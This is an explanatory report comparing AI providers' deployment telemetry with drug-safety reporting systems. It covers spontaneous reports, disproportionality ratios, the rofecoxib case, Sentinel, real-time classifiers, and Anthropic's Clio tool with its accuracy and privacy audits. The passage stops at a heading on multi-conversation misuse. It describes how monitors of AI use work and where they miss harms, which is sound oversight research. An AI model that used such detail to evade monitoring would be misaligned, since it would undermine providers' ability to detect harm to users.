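# AI deployment telemetry compared with pharmacovigilance reporting systems

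## What is being compared, and what is claimed?

Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of harms from medicines, mostly after the medicines have gone on sale. According to *SurVigilance* (2025), a paper on software for searching drug-safety databases, its main source of evidence is spontaneous reports, which are unsolicited messages from doctors, patients or others saying that a drug may have caused harm. AI deployment telemetry is the data that a deployed AI system sends to its provider. It can include what users typed, what the system answered, which outside tools it called, account details, and flags from classifiers, which are automated systems that label an exchange as showing or not showing a given kind of content or behaviour.

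AI deployment telemetry and pharmacovigilance reports both exist to show what a product does once the public has it. A company with a hosted model, meaning one that runs on servers the provider or a cloud partner controls, can record every exchange customers have with it. No drug manufacturer has a comparable record of each tablet its customers swallow. This difference is the basis for the claim that AI companies can observe a released product far better than any drug regulator can.

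### What approval leaves unknown

A manufacturer tests a new medicine on volunteers before a regulator allows its sale. According to Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, these trials usually include at most about 3,000 participants and tend to leave out people with several illnesses, people who take other medicines, and the youngest and oldest patients. Researchers also rarely discover slow-developing harms before sale, and *From narrative descriptions to MedDRA* (2016) gives cancers as an example.

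A trial's size limits its ability to detect rare reactions. If a reaction affects a fraction *p* of patients, the chance of at least one case among *n* people taking the drug is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If all 3,000 participants in a trial take the drug, a reaction that affects 1 patient in 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. One that affects 1 in 10,000 has only a 26% chance, and a single case among 3,000 people would rarely make anyone suspect the drug. If a million people take the same drug, about 100 of them will have the rarer reaction.

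Chemists cannot fully predict a drug's effects from its molecule. Balendran and colleagues point out that the precise mechanism of some widely prescribed drugs remains unknown, and that the first explanation for others turned out to be wrong. Engineers face a similar difficulty with neural networks, the programs behind chatbots. They can inspect every number inside a network and still be unable to work out how it will answer a stranger's question. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue that information from before release is not enough to fully predict an AI system's effects, because the risks depend on how people use it and which other tools they connect to it.

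Evaluation is still possible. As *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) observes, pharmacologists can establish that a treatment works without knowing its active ingredient, and evaluators can do the same for AI. But trust in a drug or an AI system then depends partly on observing its use, so the quality of that observation matters a good deal.

### A rash and a dangerous answer

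If a woman develops a rash nine days after starting a new blood-pressure tablet, she may blame a new soap. If she mentions the rash to her doctor, the doctor has to suspect the tablet and find time to file a report. *From narrative descriptions to MedDRA* describes an Italian form with separate sections for the patient, the reaction, the drug treatments and the reporter. According to Balendran and colleagues, a full report also gives the dose, the dates, the batch number, the reason for the prescription, any other medicines, how the reaction was treated and how it ended.

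The report goes into a database such as the US Food and Drug Administration's Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) or its European counterpart, EudraVigilance. FAERS received more than two million reports of suspected harms in 2025, nearly three times the 2011 volume, according to *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (2026). Analysts search the database for a signal, which is evidence strong enough to justify investigating whether a product causes a harm, but not proof that it does. They may ask whether the rash faded when the woman stopped the tablet (a "dechallenge") and whether it came back when she took it again (a "rechallenge"). If the evidence supports a link, the regulator can change the label or, in extreme cases, take the drug off the market. If neither the woman nor her doctor reports the rash, it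 adds to under-reporting, the share of harms that never reach the system.

Suppose a man with toothache asks a hosted chatbot how many painkillers he can safely take, and the chatbot gives a dangerous dose in its answer. If the provider keeps logs, it stores the question and answer with the time, account and model version. A classifier may flag the exchange for a human reviewer. The man has not complained to anyone and may not know that anything is wrong.

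*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a protocol that creates a record each time a person or another program calls a medical AI model. Each record has nine fields: a header with times and identifiers, the model version, the user, the target (usually a patient), the inputs, internal artefacts such as reasoning traces, the outputs, the outcomes, and any feedback. The software writes the first part when the model starts to run, so a record exists even if the run fails, and staff can add the outcome later.

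Nobody is likely to add the outcome to the log for the man with toothache. He takes the tablets in his kitchen, and if he falls ill, the evidence will be in a hospital chart that the chatbot company will never receive. This is off-platform harm, meaning harm that happens outside the recorded exchange, and the log shows at most its beginning. The woman's report has the opposite weakness, because the harm prompted it and her doctor has to reconstruct the exposure from memory and notes.

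### The claim in its strongest form

The argument for telemetry belongs to no one author, though published work supplies evidence for several of its steps.

Pharmacovigilance systems record a drug harm only if somebody notices it, connects it with the drug and reports it. Logging an AI system's use requires none of these steps. Noori and colleagues used MedLog to monitor BEACON, a model that warns intensive-care staff in Bern of circulatory and respiratory failure. Among patients who deteriorated within eight hours, they found that the predicted risk fell as the patients' last laboratory results grew older. Bedside staff had no way to notice this pattern, so they could not have reported it.

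Logs also supply a denominator, the number of people or uses exposed, which is needed to turn a count of harms into a rate. Two million reports to FAERS do not include a count of the patients who took the same drugs and felt fine, whereas a log includes the uneventful uses. In Bern, clinicians complained that alarms went off just after patients arrived. Noori and colleagues calculated from 223,840 records of 212 patients that 16.5% of all alarms came within an hour of admission, at about the same rate in patients who later deteriorated as in those who stayed stable. The hospital then stopped sending first-hour alarms to doctors. Complaints alone would not have shown how large the problem was or whether the early alarms were useful.

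Telemetry also records exposure more precisely than drug reports do. A drug report gives the dose that was prescribed or that somebody remembers, which may not be the dose the patient took, whereas a log preserves the exposure word for word. Logging is immediate, while a reaction such as a rash is reported only after the patient has an appointment and someone fills in a form.

The last advantage is that engineers can replay an event. To repeat a drug exposure, a doctor must give the patient the suspect drug again, which is hard to justify if the first reaction was severe. An engineer can send the man's question to the same model a thousand times, change a word, or remove one component without harming anyone. For medical AI, Balendran and colleagues recommend reproducibility tests to find the conditions under which an error occurs, and ablation studies, which remove parts of a system one at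 a time to find the part responsible.

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a proposal for evaluating advanced AI over its whole life, describes continuous monitoring as uniquely able to observe harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependency and the loss of skills. Drug trials are poor at detecting slow harms, so this would be a gain. But the paper also notes that a jump in session length may be healthy engagement in adults and unhealthy attachment in adolescents, so a provider that does not know its users' ages could measure the jump exactly and still misinterpret it.

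Balendran and colleagues are less enthusiastic about logs in general. They write that automatic logs can be hard to interpret and may lack the context of the clinic where an error occurred, which makes the error harder to reproduce. The objection is strongest in hospitals, where a scanner, a nurse's habits or another program may have caused the error. It is weaker for chatbots, because their input is mostly text that the provider already has. But chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness, and an answer can depend on hidden instructions and earlier conversation, so the provider can reproduce an answer faithfully only if it has stored all of that as well.

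### Drug safety as a model for AI

Proposals to learn from drug regulation are several years old, and most of them contradict the claim by holding that AI lacks what medicine has. Balendran and colleagues trace the word "algorithmovigilance" to Embi, who coined it in 2021 for monitoring harms from algorithms in healthcare. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) drew lessons from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. AI Now Institute's *I. The Food and Drug Administration* focused on the FDA's control of pharmaceuticals and described the Ada Lovelace paper as a guide to the agency's process for medical devices.

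Attention has since moved to what happens after release. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposed a government-run system for reporting AI adverse events, modelled on those in health and transport. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended much the same to the state's governor. The two works share several contributors, but the first calls such systems passive and the second calls them proactive. "Passive" is more accurate for spontaneous reports, since the regulator waits for others to submit them. Drug regulators also use active surveillance, in which analysts search for harms in records such as insurance claims.

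The argument for these proposals is that outsiders know too little about AI systems. Gailmard and colleagues list the gap between what companies and regulators know among the main obstacles to regulating AI, and Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* states that most information about how AI systems perform after release is privately held. The public record is thin. Balendran and colleagues cite a count of 10,196 AI incidents and hazards since 2014, while FAERS received about two hundred times as many reports in 2025 alone. The categories differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Still, a chatbot company may know more about its product than any drug maker knows about its drugs, while the public and its regulators know less about chatbots than about drugs.

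Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compares three existing monitoring regimes with possible controls on AI models in use, and draws three lessons from drug surveillance. Regulators should monitor the system as people actually use it, which may differ from the system as approved. A regulator can run the reporting channel itself, which helps when the company operating the model is under suspicion. And monitoring must pick out a few severe events from many minor ones. Ansari considers none of the three regimes an exact match, and rates anti-money-laundering controls, under which banks check individual transactions, as structurally the closest. A bank's transaction record resembles an AI log much more than a doctor's letter does.

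*Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* describes a workshop whose participants repeatedly compared AI to drugs. The paper accepts the analogy as a rough guide but cautions that a drug usually has a stable chemical composition, while an AI system changes over time and behaves differently in different settings. Observations of a model may therefore no longer apply a month later.

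### Five tests

A monitoring system can be excellent at one job and useless at another, so a single verdict on whether logs or reports are better would be misleading. This report therefore uses five tests to assess the jobs separately.

| Test | Question | The rash | The dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture of events | What share of harms leaves any trace? | Only those that someone suspects and reports | Any that pass through an exchange the provider logs |
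| Denominator | Out of how many people or uses? | Missing from the reports | A count of logged exchanges |
| Detail of exposure | What exactly did the person receive? | Drug, dose and dates, as patient and doctor give them | The exact question, answer and model version |
| Knowledge of outcome | What happened to the person afterwards? | The reason for the report | Usually unknown |
| Power to act | Can those who have the evidence change or withdraw the product? | The regulator can require a warning or a withdrawal | The provider can, if it chooses to |

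The entries for the dangerous answer assume that the provider keeps the log. Under a zero data retention contract, the provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them, so the first three advantages are smaller. A clean record, a period of monitored use in which no harm of a given kind was found, means little without the denominator (the number of uses) and some idea of whether the monitoring would have caught the harm.

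Noori and colleagues, who advocate logging, write that the link between a model's output and a patient's outcome is often indirect and delayed, and that the relevant data may lie outside the AI system. Because the hospital had the charts as well as the log, they could show that BEACON underrated patients who later deteriorated, but a chatbot provider rarely has both kinds of record. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) lists extending monitoring to health outcomes as a long-term aim and data silos between organisations as an obstacle.

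A provider's greatest advantage may be its power to act, but that power depends on hosting the model. Ansari lists output filters, limits on request rates and an off-switch among the controls that the major commercial providers already have in production. Drug recalls are slower and involve more people, but they are common. Balendran and colleagues give an average of more than 1,300 a year, though this figure covers any product the FDA considers in breach of its laws, so it cannot serve as a count of side effects that trials missed. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the developer has no off-switch to use, and the user's own computer may be the only place where a record exists.

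## How do drug regulators find a harm from incomplete reports?

A drug regulator has no complete record of who takes a medicine and what happens to them afterwards, so its analysts compare the reports for different drugs. If liver failure makes up a much larger share of the reports for one drug than for others, they investigate. This method is good at finding rare and unusual reactions, but it cannot measure how common a reaction is, and it can miss a large rise in an illness that many people get anyway. Regulators therefore also search insurance and hospital records, which hold some of the information that reports lack.

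### From the doctor to the database

Suppose the woman with the rash does tell her doctor, and the doctor suspects the new blood-pressure tablet. The European Medicines Agency, in *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026), asks people to report a suspected side effect even if they are unsure the medicine caused it, and even if the package leaflet already lists it.

International guidelines set four minimum requirements for a valid report: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. Initials or an age are enough to identify the patient. A doctor's note that a 58-year-old woman developed a rash while taking a named tablet is therefore valid, even without the dose, the dates or her other medicines. The requirements are minimal because staff can ask for missing details later, but only about cases that have been reported.

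The doctor can report the rash to the national regulator or to the manufacturer, which must pass the report on within a legal deadline. The woman can also report it herself. According to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), patients and consumers in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) sent 113,300 reports in 2025. That was about 6% of the year's reports on medicines already on sale, and 11% fewer than in 2024.

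Staff then translate the reporter's words into the standard terms of the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), so that "red blotches" and "skin eruption" can end up in the same count. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) lists eye irritation, eye pain, eye inflammation and itching of the eye separately among the coded reactions to a glaucoma eye drop. A coder could reasonably put one sore eye under several of these terms. If coders spread a harm over all four, analysts will find it harder to spot.

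Drug names need the same treatment. In 2025 the European Medicines Agency recoded 84,358 entries for medicines and active substances. Its staff also look for duplicates, because the woman, her doctor and the manufacturer may all report the same rash. They assessed 202,820 pairs of suspected duplicates that year and created 106,666 merged reports, about twice as many as in 2024, partly because they had changed the matching algorithm.

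Many reports remain incomplete even after this work. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies of report quality. In Catalonia, 17.5% of 824 reports of serious reactions did not give the time between starting the drug and the reaction, and researchers in Japan could not establish it in 14.9% of more than 8,000 reports. Without that interval, an assessor cannot rule out that the reaction began before the patient took the drug. French researchers judged only 12.7% of 613 reports from general practitioners to be well documented, while in studies from Sweden, the Netherlands, Norway and India the share ranged from 48% to nearly 100%. The researchers used different standards, so these figures do not show that French doctors write worse reports.

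### The American and European databases

On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which replaces FAERS, the database for drug reports, along with the databases for vaccines and for animal drugs and foods. The agency planned to add medical devices, human food and tobacco products by the end of May. Each year it had been processing about 6 million reports in seven separate databases, at a cost of about $37 million. Drugs and biological medicines account for roughly a third of the reports.

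The FDA said AEMS publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. Drug reports had already switched to daily publication while FAERS was still running, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA starts publishing daily adverse event data*. Faster publication lets the public see raw reports sooner, but staff still need time to evaluate them. CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* pointed out that the agency had not made clear how it would check the credibility of reports published in real time.

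Under a 2007 law, the FDA posts a quarterly list, *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, of products for which its staff have found a potential signal in the database. Staff are still evaluating these signals, and the FDA stresses that it has not yet concluded that a listed drug carries the risk. Staff may later decide that no action is necessary, or ask for more data before they act.

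The European database, EudraVigilance, held 31,253,245 reports by the end of 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency. These cover only 17,898,709 cases, because each follow-up on a patient counts as another report. In 2025 the database received 1,765,581 reports on medicines already on sale, 0.5% more than in 2024, and 64% of them came from outside the European Economic Area. Some EudraVigilance cases will also be in the American database, so adding the two totals would count some patients twice.

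### Harms that nobody reports

These databases are huge, but they contain a small fraction of the harms that occur. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% of reactions had not been reported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

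These figures vary too much for analysts to use them to correct the totals. If 82% of reactions go unreported, the true number is about 5.6 times the number of reports, and if 98% do, it is 50 times. The rates also vary among serious reactions. Five general-practice studies found that doctors failed to report 80% of the more serious reactions, compared with 95% of all reactions, but in five hospital studies a median of 95% of serious reactions went unreported. In 19 studies that each looked at a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, the median was 85%.

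Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a reaction, usually to a drug, in which the skin blisters and comes away over much of the body. Doctors can hardly overlook it, yet Mittmann, Knowles and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the Extent of Under-Reporting of Serious Adverse Drug Reactions*, found that Canada's reporting programme received only 25 reports of it between 1995 and 2000, including six deaths. Hospital discharge records contained 4,349 admissions under a code that also covers milder conditions. The researchers estimated that 674 of these (15.5%) were toxic epidermal necrolysis, which would mean doctors had reported about 4% of cases. A second estimate, based on the 250 patients with the condition admitted to burn centres, puts the reporting rate at 10%.

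Aung and colleagues repeat the 4% and present the 674 as the total number of episodes, though it was an estimate. The 10% is probably too high, because the burn centres' count leaves out patients treated at other hospitals. Either way, at least nine in ten cases of a life-threatening reaction were never reported to the programme. Some hospitals do much better. Aung and colleagues cite an Australian study of 81 patients with severe skin reactions, in which 71.6% of cases had a report.

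The reports regulators receive are not a random sample of the reactions patients have. Contreras-Salinas and colleagues, who work for the manufacturer of a glaucoma drop, compared spontaneous reports about the drop with a study in Peru in which staff telephoned 246 patients three times over 60 days. The calls turned up 94 reactions, or 64 per 10,000 daily doses. Spontaneous reports from 13 countries over five and a half years came to 75 reactions, or 0.004 per 10,000 daily doses sold. The rate from the calls was more than 16,000 times as high, although some of the doses sold were surely never used. Mild eye irritation, which the product information already lists, made up 81% of the reactions from the calls but only 25% of the spontaneous reports. Unlisted reactions made up 3% of those from the calls and 25% of the spontaneous reports.

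This bias towards the unexpected helps analysts look for new harms. The telephone study covered too few people to find rare reactions, and its 94 reactions fell under 11 MedDRA terms, whereas the 75 spontaneous reports fell under 36. A regulator that relied on the calls alone would know the rate of eye irritation well but would have no reports of hair loss, for example. A report of hair loss does not prove that the eye drop caused it.

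In one survey that Aung and colleagues cite, physicians' reasons for not reporting a reaction included that it was already well known (75.6%), that it was too trivial (71.1%), and that they were unsure of the cause (66.3%). Regulators ask for suspected reactions, so doctors don't need to be sure of the cause to report one. Many patients don't know that they can report. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023) reviewed 13 studies in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*. Ten linked underreporting to ignorance of the reporting system or of the reaction, and six to complacency, mostly the belief that only safe drugs reach the market.

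### Comparing reports with reports

Regulators can still learn something from such a database, because under-reporting often affects a drug and its comparators alike. The technique, disproportionality analysis, starts with a table that divides all reports by drug and by event. Imagine a database of one million reports:

| | The event | Any other event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 30 (*a*) | 970 (*b*) | 1,000 |
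| All other drugs | 2,000 (*c*) | 997,000 (*d*) | 999,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the share of reports that mention the event for this drug with the share for all other drugs:

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = 0.03 ÷ 0.002002 ≈ 15.0

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares, which means dividing reports of the event by reports of everything else:

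ROR = (*a* / *b*) ÷ (*c* / *d*) = *ad* / *bc* ≈ 15.4

The information component (IC) compares the 30 reports with the number *E* that analysts would expect if the drug and the event had no connection in the database. The drug has 1,000 of the million reports, and the event has 2,030, so *E* = 1,000 × 2,030 ÷ 1,000,000 = 2.03. Then:

IC = log₂[(*a* + 0.5) / (*E* + 0.5)] = log₂(30.5 / 2.53) ≈ 3.6

An IC of 0 means that the number of reports matches expectation, and each additional point means a doubling. The two halves in the formula pull the IC toward 0 when counts are small. If the drug had only 100 reports and three of them mentioned the event, the ROR would still be 15.4, but the IC would fall to 2.3. Without the halves, the IC would stay at 3.9, and three reports would count as much as thirty.

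Analysts who use the ROR look at its confidence interval for the same reason. With 30 reports, the 95% interval runs from about 10.7 to 22.2, and with three it runs from about 4.9 to 49. Analysts usually require at least three reports and an interval entirely above 1 before they call a result a signal.

The ROR can stay the same even when many reports are missing. If doctors send half as many reports of any kind about this drug, *a* falls to 15 and *b* to 485, and the ROR stays at 15.4. If doctors everywhere send half as many reports of this event, *a* falls to 15 and *c* to 1,000, and the ROR is still 15.4. This happens whenever the chance that somebody reports a harm is a factor for the drug multiplied by a factor for the event, because both factors appear in the numerator and denominator of *ad* / *bc* and cancel. The PRR is nearly as stable, rising from 15.0 to 15.2 when doctors report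 half as many of the events.

A change in how people report this particular event with this particular drug does not cancel out of the ROR. If a newspaper story about the pair triples its reports from 30 to 90, the ROR triples to about 46, although the drug is no more dangerous than before. Critics of AEMS warned of this effect in The Scientist's *The FDA's New Adverse Event Dashboard*. They also noted that the database still contains duplicates, which inflate the result unless analysts remove them. If ten of the original 30 reports were duplicates, the correct ROR would be 10.3.

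A real signal can also weaken for reasons unrelated to its cause. Suppose the drug also causes nausea, and regulators receive 3,000 additional reports of it. The cell *b* rises from 970 to 3,970, and the ROR for the original event drops from 15.4 to 3.8. Many reports of the same event for another product can also lower the ROR by increasing *c*. European regulators have assessed how much reports from the COVID-19 period masked signals for other medicines in this way, according to the European Medicines Agency.

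None of these measures gives an incidence. Thirty reports could come from 10,000 patients or from 10 million, and the table would look the same. Because of under-reporting, those 30 reports could also stand for 40 events or for 1,500. A ratio of 15 means that, relative to everything else they report, people report the event 15 times as often with this drug as with other drugs. It does not mean that a patient's risk is 15 times higher.

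### How many signals hold up?

Few potential signals lead to a full assessment. In 2025 the European Medicines Agency reviewed 1,201 of them, 68% of which came from screening EudraVigilance and 27% from the scientific literature. It closed 894 after review, kept 99 under observation, and was still working on 175 at the end of the year. The remaining 33, or 2.7%, went to its Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee for a full assessment.

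The committee assessed 60 signals in all, including 27 from national regulators. The agency calls these "confirmed", which means that a lead assessor agreed they deserved the committee's attention, not that the drug caused the harm. Twenty-six of them (43%) led to a change in the product information, such as a warning about appendicitis with the antipsychotic clozapine. Routine monitoring was enough for 12. One, about elderly people who needed hospital treatment after a live chikungunya vaccine, led to a formal review of the product, and 21 were still open at the end of the year. Of the 39 that the committee had settled or referred, about 70% led to a change in the product information or a formal review. The early screening produces many false alarms, but the signals that reach the committee have been much better filtered.

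Manufacturers did worse when they searched the database themselves. In a pilot that began in 2018, they sent the regulators 61 separate signal notifications. The regulators judged 13 valid, and only one of these reached the committee. The EU has since stopped requiring companies to send such notifications.

Signals from academic researchers are weaker still. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, collected 56 supposedly new reactions to 24 drugs that researchers had found by disproportionality analysis. They searched for later studies of these reactions and found none that confirmed any of them. A cohort study had tested one, miscarriage after antiviral drugs, and found no link. Some of the 56 may still be real, because hardly anyone had tested them, and the search may have missed studies that appeared too late or in places it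 did not cover.

Loke and colleagues observe that anyone can download the reports, run hundreds of comparisons in a short time and publish the striking ones. If a researcher tests 1,000 unrelated pairs and counts every 95% interval that lies above 1, chance alone will produce about 25 signals. Loke and colleagues also cite a study of 125 suspected effects of six drugs, in which the reporting odds ratios correlated only weakly with the odds ratios in systematic reviews of clinical studies. Another team compared 15 reactions with observational studies and found a good match, but it had chosen reactions that regulators had already acted on.

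### Why rofecoxib was hard to catch

The examples so far involve events that stand out. Merck's painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) raised the risk of heart attacks, which stand out less because they are already common in the older people who take painkillers for arthritis. Merck began selling the drug in the United States in 1999 and withdrew it in September 2004, after tens of millions of people had taken it.

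The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a trial of whether rofecoxib prevented bowel polyps. Researchers gave about 2,600 people either the drug or a placebo. The drug nearly doubled the risk of heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events, which occurred at 1.50 per 100 patient-years on rofecoxib and 0.78 on placebo.

The difference of 0.72 events per 100 patient-years is too small for one doctor to notice. A doctor with 20 patients continuously on rofecoxib would see about one additional event every seven years, on top of the one expected about every six years without the drug. Nothing about a heart attack in a 70-year-old shows that a painkiller caused it, so the doctor has no particular reason to send a report. Yet over a million patient-years, the same difference amounts to 7,200 additional events.

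Toxic epidermal necrolysis is much rarer than heart attacks. Mittmann and colleagues put it at 0.4 to 1.3 cases per million people a year. A drug that caused ten more cases per million patient-years would raise the rate to more than eight times its usual level, and each case would prompt a doctor to ask what the patient had been taking. Spontaneous reporting is far better suited to finding those ten cases than the 7,200. Even if doctors had reported heart attacks on rofecoxib at the same rate as on other drugs, a doubling of the risk would have given an ROR of about 2, and a little publicity alone can produce a ratio that high.

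Missing reports were only part of the problem. In a trial that Merck published in 2000, 0.4% of patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, against 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, an explanation that could not be ruled out until a trial compared rofecoxib with a placebo. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues examined the records of 1.4 million members of Kaiser Permanente, an American insurer that also runs hospitals. They reported in 2005 that the odds of serious heart disease were about 1.6 times as high in people taking rofecoxib as in those taking celecoxib, a similar drug. They could make this comparison because Kaiser's records showed both which prescriptions members had collected and who had later gone to hospital.

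### Searching records instead of waiting

In 2007 the US Congress told the FDA to build a system for active surveillance of this kind. After a pilot called Mini-Sentinel, the agency launched the full Sentinel System in 2016. Participating insurers and health systems hold records on well over 100 million people, which they keep on their own computers in a common format. To answer a question, the FDA's team sends each partner the same program, and the partner runs it on its own data and returns only summary results.

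A typical study compares people who have just started the drug with people who have just started an alternative for the same illness. The program follows each person from the first prescription until they stop taking the drug, leave the insurer or have the event, which appears as a diagnosis code on a hospital claim. Analysts divide each group's events by its total time at risk. If 40 events occur in 20,000 patient-years on one drug and 20 in the same amount of time on the other, the rates are 2 and 1 per 1,000 patient-years. Even a large number of spontaneous reports cannot supply those figures.

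After the blood thinner dabigatran came onto the American market in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. Doctors had known for decades that the older drug warfarin causes bleeding and seldom reported it, but they were more likely to report bleeding on a new drug. Because this bias was specific to one drug and one side effect, it does not cancel out in the reporting odds ratio (ROR). When the agency used Mini-Sentinel to compare new users of the two drugs, it found no higher rate of bleeding in the brain or gut with dabigatran than with warfarin.

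That first comparison made little allowance for differences between the patients. In 2014 the FDA published a study of more than 134,000 older patients in Medicare, the federal insurance programme. Those on dabigatran had fewer strokes, fewer bleeds in the brain and fewer deaths than those on warfarin, but more major bleeding in the gut. Both studies used insurance records, but the better analysis in the second changed the conclusion about gut bleeding.

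Claims records have other weaknesses. A claim shows that a patient collected a drug, but she may not have taken it. Claims usually omit smoking and over-the-counter painkillers, which both affect the risk of heart attacks and bleeding. Americans also change insurers, so a cancer that takes ten years to develop may appear in a different insurer's data from the drug that caused it. A new drug needs enough users before a comparison can detect a harm. Analysts also usually have to specify in advance which event to look for, and they often choose it because of a spontaneous report.

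European regulators want to combine the two approaches more closely. At a 2025 meeting, members of their joint group on signal methods unanimously prioritized using routine care data in signal work, according to the European Medicines Agency. A regulator with both kinds of evidence can learn of an unexpected reaction from a few doctors' reports, then measure its rate in patients who never reported anything.

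## What do AI companies' logs show that drug reports cannot?

A company that logs its chatbot's conversations can count how often a certain kind of exchange occurs, including those that nobody complained about. It can also feed past conversations to an unreleased model and see how that model would have answered. Drug reports don't allow either kind of analysis. But the company's counts come from classifiers, and when an event is rare, the estimate can double if the classifier errs slightly more often than its developers believe.

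### Classifiers that run during a conversation

A classifier can flag an exchange before the user reads the answer, which gives the provider a chance to prevent the harm, whereas a doctor can report a rash only after the patient has it. ChatGPT's classifiers check text, images and audio in real time, and human reviewers help identify harmful material, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025). A router, a program that chooses the model for each reply, can pass a conversation that shows acute distress to a different model. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* reports that OpenAI's slower "reasoning" models follow safety guidelines more consistently.

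A single conversation may contain too little information to judge the risk. If the man with toothache asks how many painkillers he can take, the question looks ordinary unless he wrote about wanting to die in another conversation two days earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that a specially trained model writes and the company keeps for a limited time. In tests where the danger emerged over several conversations, the notes increased the rate of safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. OpenAI designed the tests to be hard, so the gain in ordinary use could be quite different. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes.

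A mistaken flag at this stage does fairly little harm, since the user gets a more cautious answer or the number of a helpline he doesn't need. A provider can therefore set its classifiers to flag even doubtful cases, but a count of those flags would then greatly overstate how often the problem occurs.

### How Clio sorts conversations

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, built a tool called Clio to study large numbers of conversations after they have taken place. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works. Claude does the reading, so that most employees see only descriptions of groups of conversations. If the man with toothache had asked Claude about painkillers, Clio would have processed his conversation in these steps:

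1. A program records simple attributes such as the number of turns, and Claude answers set questions about the conversation, such as which language it is in and what the user wants. Each attribute is called a facet. The answer here might be "asks how many painkillers are safe for toothache".
2. A second model converts that summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then divides all the summaries into groups, often thousands of them. The man's question would probably join others about painkiller doses, even if those users had chosen different words.
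3. Claude reads a sample of the summaries in each group and writes a title and a short description.
4. Claude arranges the groups under broader headings, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen categories and work down to the narrow ones.
5. Analysts explore the result as a map or a tree. They can colour it by any attribute, for example the share of conversations in which Claude refused a request.

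Clio has four privacy barriers. Claude is instructed to leave out private details both when it writes the summaries and when it writes the group descriptions. The software discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, and a model finally removes descriptions that still contain private information.

Clio would therefore show Anthropic how many people ask about painkiller doses. It would show that Claude had given this man a dangerous dose only if an analyst had included a question about wrong doses among the facets and enough other people had also been given wrong doses.

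Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, or about 0.05 cents per conversation. The FDA's old databases cost about $6 per report, but the two figures cover different work.

### How accurate is it?

Tamkin and colleagues created 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics and tested whether Clio could sort them by topic. It sorted 94% correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing. On another 19,488 conversations about 18 disturbing topics, such as illegal drug manufacture, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which probably also made the test conversations worse.

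Claude both wrote and sorted these conversations, and real users more often change the subject, use slang and leave things out. The manual checks on real conversations are more convincing, though much smaller. Reviewers read 200 conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The inaccurate summaries usually omitted some of the user's requests from long conversations with several topics. Reviewers also examined 5,904 group assignments and found that about 3% of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there.

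For the privacy audit, a model scored material from 5,000 conversations on a five-point scale, where the lowest two scores meant that the text could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. About 10% of the raw conversations and about 1.5% of the summaries got one of those scores, but none of the group descriptions that analysts see did. The scoring model was 98% accurate on 1,237 test examples.

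Anthropic later asked outsiders to attack the system, which it renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from published results and failed. The team did link one group to a popular open-source project, because its description repeated distinctive phrases from that software. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users in a group substantially, which will protect users better but hide more of the rare problems from anyone who works with the published data.

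### Misuse that looks harmless one conversation at a time

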